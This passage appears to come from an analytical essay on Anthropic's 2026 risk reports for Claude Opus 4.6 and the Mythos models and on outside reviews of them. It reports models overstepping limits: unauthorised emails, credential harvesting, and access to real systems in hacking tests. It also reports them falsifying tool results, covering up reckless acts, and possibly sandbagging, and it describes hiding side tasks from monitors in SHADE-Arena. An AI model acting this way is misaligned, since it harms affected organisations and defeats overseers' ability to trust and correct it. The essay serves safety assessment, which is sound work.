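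Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 its training code and asked it to score every reinforcement-learning environment from 0, for an ordinary, well-defined task, to 100, for a highly concerning one. Anthropic asked it to consider whether the task encouraged goals in the world beyond the task itself, and whether gaining resources or influence, or avoiding shutdown, would help a model earn its reward. No environment scored above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority. The highest-scoring environments were mathematics problems whose prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, the precaution that MacDiarmid and colleagues had tested.

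This screening addresses the danger Cohen and colleagues described, in which rewards for long-term success teach an agent to escape human control. Anthropic said it avoided tasks that were extremely long or took place in the real world, the kinds most likely to teach this. But a score of 18 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same grader would score an environment deliberately built to reward power-seeking. The grader was also another Claude model, which may have missed the same problems as the people and models that built the tasks. And a model can learn the wrong goal even from a correctly scored task, as the maze with the green arrow showed.

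Anthropic's third reason was that its researchers had found coherent misalignment hard to produce even on purpose. Small changes to normal training did not easily produce it. In one experiment, the researchers had to add intensive training to stop a model from readily confessing the goal they had given it. These experiments mostly used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

### How an inability supports a claim about motives

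The tests behind claim 2 found bad behaviour. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials aggressively, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. When told to pursue one narrow objective in a simulation with other agents, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive them. Anthropic thought a simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained most of this well, and saw no sign of a more specific goal that the model would work to hide.

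A model with a hidden goal might produce the same record, which is why Anthropic needed claim 3. Suppose claim 1 leaves a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous coherent goal, and that a model without one always passes the tests. A pass would lower that chance to about 0.6 per cent if a model with such a goal could hide it one time in twenty, but only to about 5 per cent if it could hide it half the time. If it could always hide the goal, the chance would stay at 10 per cent after a pass.

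Part of the evidence for claim 3 was that Opus 4.6 still got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, which suggested that it wasn't reliable enough to keep a secret through a very large number of interactions. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, and it succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a model would succeed at five independent side tasks in a row about once in 5,000 tries. But sabotage is probably harder to hide than a goal, because a model can hide a goal just by behaving well until the tests are over.

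Anthropic also checked its auditing methods on models with planted faults. An automated auditor found 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had given an older model. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for limited ability and is one of the forms of sabotage Anthropic worries about. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

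The hidden-task test could have understated Opus 4.6's ability, because Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on the task and could not firmly rule out sandbagging. Anthropic thought sandbagging unlikely for the reasons it gave under claim 1. The argument is therefore partly circular. Claim 3, about an ability, makes the tests of motive more convincing, but the evidence for claim 3 depends on already thinking that a bad motive is unlikely.

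Anthropic admitted that its case against context-dependent misalignment was "somewhat weaker". Claim 3 helps little here, because a model that behaves well outside the triggering situation has nothing to hide during the tests. Detection depends mainly on whether the testers happened to try that situation. Anthropic knew of no way to rule out triggers it had not tried, and it expected a narrow fault deliberately planted in the training data to be especially hard to find. It therefore assumed in the rest of the report that rare forms of this misalignment might exist, including in settings where they could contribute to sabotage.

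### A narrow margin on long-term planning

Claim 4 was already becoming hard to support in February, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it could not yet manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities. But the sample was small. Even if about 17 per cent of all such staff had disagreed, a random group of 16 would have had a 5 per cent chance of including none of them.

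One test result suggested the opposite. Using new supporting software, the model made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold improvement as equal to 40 hours of expert work. The new software more than doubled the model's performance compared with the standard setup, a sign that ordinary testing had not brought out its full ability. Anthropic called its case for ruling out this level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold.

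Anthropic's argument already relied mostly on motives. Anthropic described eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Its summary lists a lack of propensity as a strong protection against three pathways and a moderate one against the other five. It doesn't list any limit on ability as a protection in its own right. Such limits helped indirectly, by giving Anthropic more confidence in its tests and safeguards.

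### METR's reviews of the February reports

METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It based its agreement partly on the model's weeks of public use, which is evidence a developer doesn't have before a release. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR assessed both the original of 11 February and a version it received on 3 March.

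METR was more critical of a claim based largely on inability. In its wider February report, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research and development (R&D) as very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 was far from able to do this fully. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report does not adequately support this conclusion, which rests mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) published an updated review to account for Anthropic's planned changes to the public text, but it still finds the support inadequate.

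### Which inability claims survived Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a larger jump in ability than most earlier releases had brought. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require the restriction.

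Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reorganises the argument around estimates of how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. Anthropic gave less weight than before to similarity with earlier models, because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. It also stopped relying on the argument that the model lacked opportunity. Staff used the model widely as an autonomous agent, and it had the chance to take most of the actions required by the six pathways that Anthropic now considered. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out any of them on the basis of limited access alone.

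Anthropic also dropped the general claim about long-term planning. It thought that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task the pathways required if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The remaining inability claims covered three abilities and were about acting secretly and succeeding on the first try.

The first was *opaque reasoning*, or working through a problem without writing down the steps. Mythos Preview did much better on hard mathematics when it wrote out its reasoning. Replacing the written reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its results, which suggests that the original wording held no hidden code. But Anthropic had also discovered that the scoring program mistakenly had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, which might have taught the model to make that reasoning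 look good. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, although the February report had said that Anthropic did not train its models in ways that would directly encourage such behaviour.

The second was keeping secrets. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length in SHADE-Arena, it completed the hidden task unnoticed about 3.8 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never did. In another test, researchers gave each model a password and told it never to reveal the password, which an automated investigator then tried to extract. No recent model could reliably keep the password secret through a long conversation.

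The third was choosing the right moment to act. When told to attempt a hidden task only if it was confident of success, Mythos Preview attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a second set of tasks, so the first result may have been luck. Under realistic conditions, the model also failed to take a given action at a chosen low rate, which it would have to do to misbehave too rarely for testers to notice.

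Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on both the password test and the test of rare actions, which is surprising for a much stronger model. Such a drop can indicate sandbagging. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it doubted the model could plan such a well-judged failure without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. But in a separate test, the model had deliberately chosen a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

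Some of the tests may also have been too hard. They put the secret in the prompt, where a model might easily repeat it, whereas a model with a real hidden goal would not have that goal written in its prompt. Anthropic also had not fine-tuned the model on these tasks. It was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview could not hide a coherent goal from its tests. In February, it had said that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to do so.

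### Better motives and greater danger

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

Early versions had sometimes taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to cover this up. The first of these versions had passed a 24-hour alignment review by Anthropic before the company let staff use it widely on 24 February. Anthropic later said that it had not known the level of risk at that point. The tests had missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light when staff used the model for complex work. This is a clear case of a motivation test failing to represent real use.

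Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised acts such as gaining unauthorised access. All the severe incidents it knew of came from versions of the model that predated its most effective changes. It also screened the training environments again for incentives to seek power. No environment scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. A separate check for flaws in scoring failed to catch some faulty environments before Anthropic trained the model on them.

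The April report also explains why Anthropic worries most about coherent goals. A model that pursues a bad goal in every context is more likely to be pursuing it when the best opportunity for harm arises, and many small acts could add up to a catastrophe. Auditors also have more chances to catch such a model than one with a narrow trigger. Anthropic therefore relied more on experience from using the model inside the company when assessing context-dependent misalignment.

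It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### From "very low" to "low"

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the open internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not known about it when it published the February report. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

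Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, caused the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent incidents. The new risk report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful.

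The incidents did not reveal an ambitious goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its February report, Anthropic had similarly explained the bad behaviour of Opus 4.6 as a drive to complete its tasks, and thought it unlikely to contribute to any pathway to catastrophe. A model can therefore attack a real company's computers without having a dangerous coherent goal, so the weak point is the premise that harm requires one.

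The August argument makes room for this. Anthropic set out eight claims, of which four bear most directly on the two exclusions:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
- Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.

Under two of these claims, a model may have unwanted tendencies, but they will do little harm. The stricter exclusion now covers only misalignment that is unknown, severe and "pervasive" (previously "coherent").

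Anthropic supports this narrower exclusion with four lines of evidence. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It considers the misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, its experiments with deliberately harmful training and the way it trained these particular models. Together, the four support a conclusion of "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. But if the models had stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believed, both the alignment tests and the clean record of earlier models would be less convincing.

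This exclusion is important because Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe if pervasive misalignment were present. Anthropic acknowledged, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

### Outside reviews of the August report

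In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to publish. He found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company had not left out the worst.

That assumption is difficult for outsiders to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's written argument can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover an incident the developer missed, as Anthropic did with the one from January.

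METR had much more access when it examined the automation of R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore again doubted a claim of inability. It also published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

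This problem particularly affects capability exclusions, because the best evidence about what a model can do in AI research comes from inside the company, and publishing that evidence in detail may help competitors build similar models.

### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, kept the rating at "low" and attributed the change from "very low" to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Anthropic had not found a new dangerous goal, but it was less confident in its evidence that there wasn't one. It still claimed that the model lacked some capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below its own researchers and engineers and, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. METR's testing was consistent with the judgement about research.

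Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk as low. By the company's own measurements, the model was the most situationally aware of its recent models. Anthropic acknowledged that awareness of tests affects its confidence in a model's safety. But cheema pointed out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

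In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low, but disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated R&D. He pointed to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The April threshold was AI compressing two years of progress into one, a factor of 2, but Anthropic revised it in August. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but decides by overall impression, without saying what result would have changed its mind. Unless Anthropic specifies such a result, people outside the company can't tell when the exclusion has failed.

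The table lists the main claims for each model. The ratings are for misalignment, and the inability claims for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 come from Anthropic's separate assessments of R&D and weapons.

| Model | Inability claims | Motive claims | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals; limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning | Very low chance of dangerous coherent goals; weaker case on context-dependent misalignment | Very low but not negligible |
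| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Cannot reliably perform complex tasks in secret, keep secrets or pick the best moment to act | No dangerous coherent goals, with less weight on similarity to earlier models; sometimes reckless in finishing a task | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 (August) | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely; low expected harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Low |
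| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Well below Anthropic's own researchers; cannot replace rare weapons experts | As in August, with more uncertainty than before the incidents | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Below the thresholds for automated R&D (disputed by Mowshowitz) and novel weapons | Misalignment risk unchanged, though the model is more aware of tests than other recent Claude models | Low |
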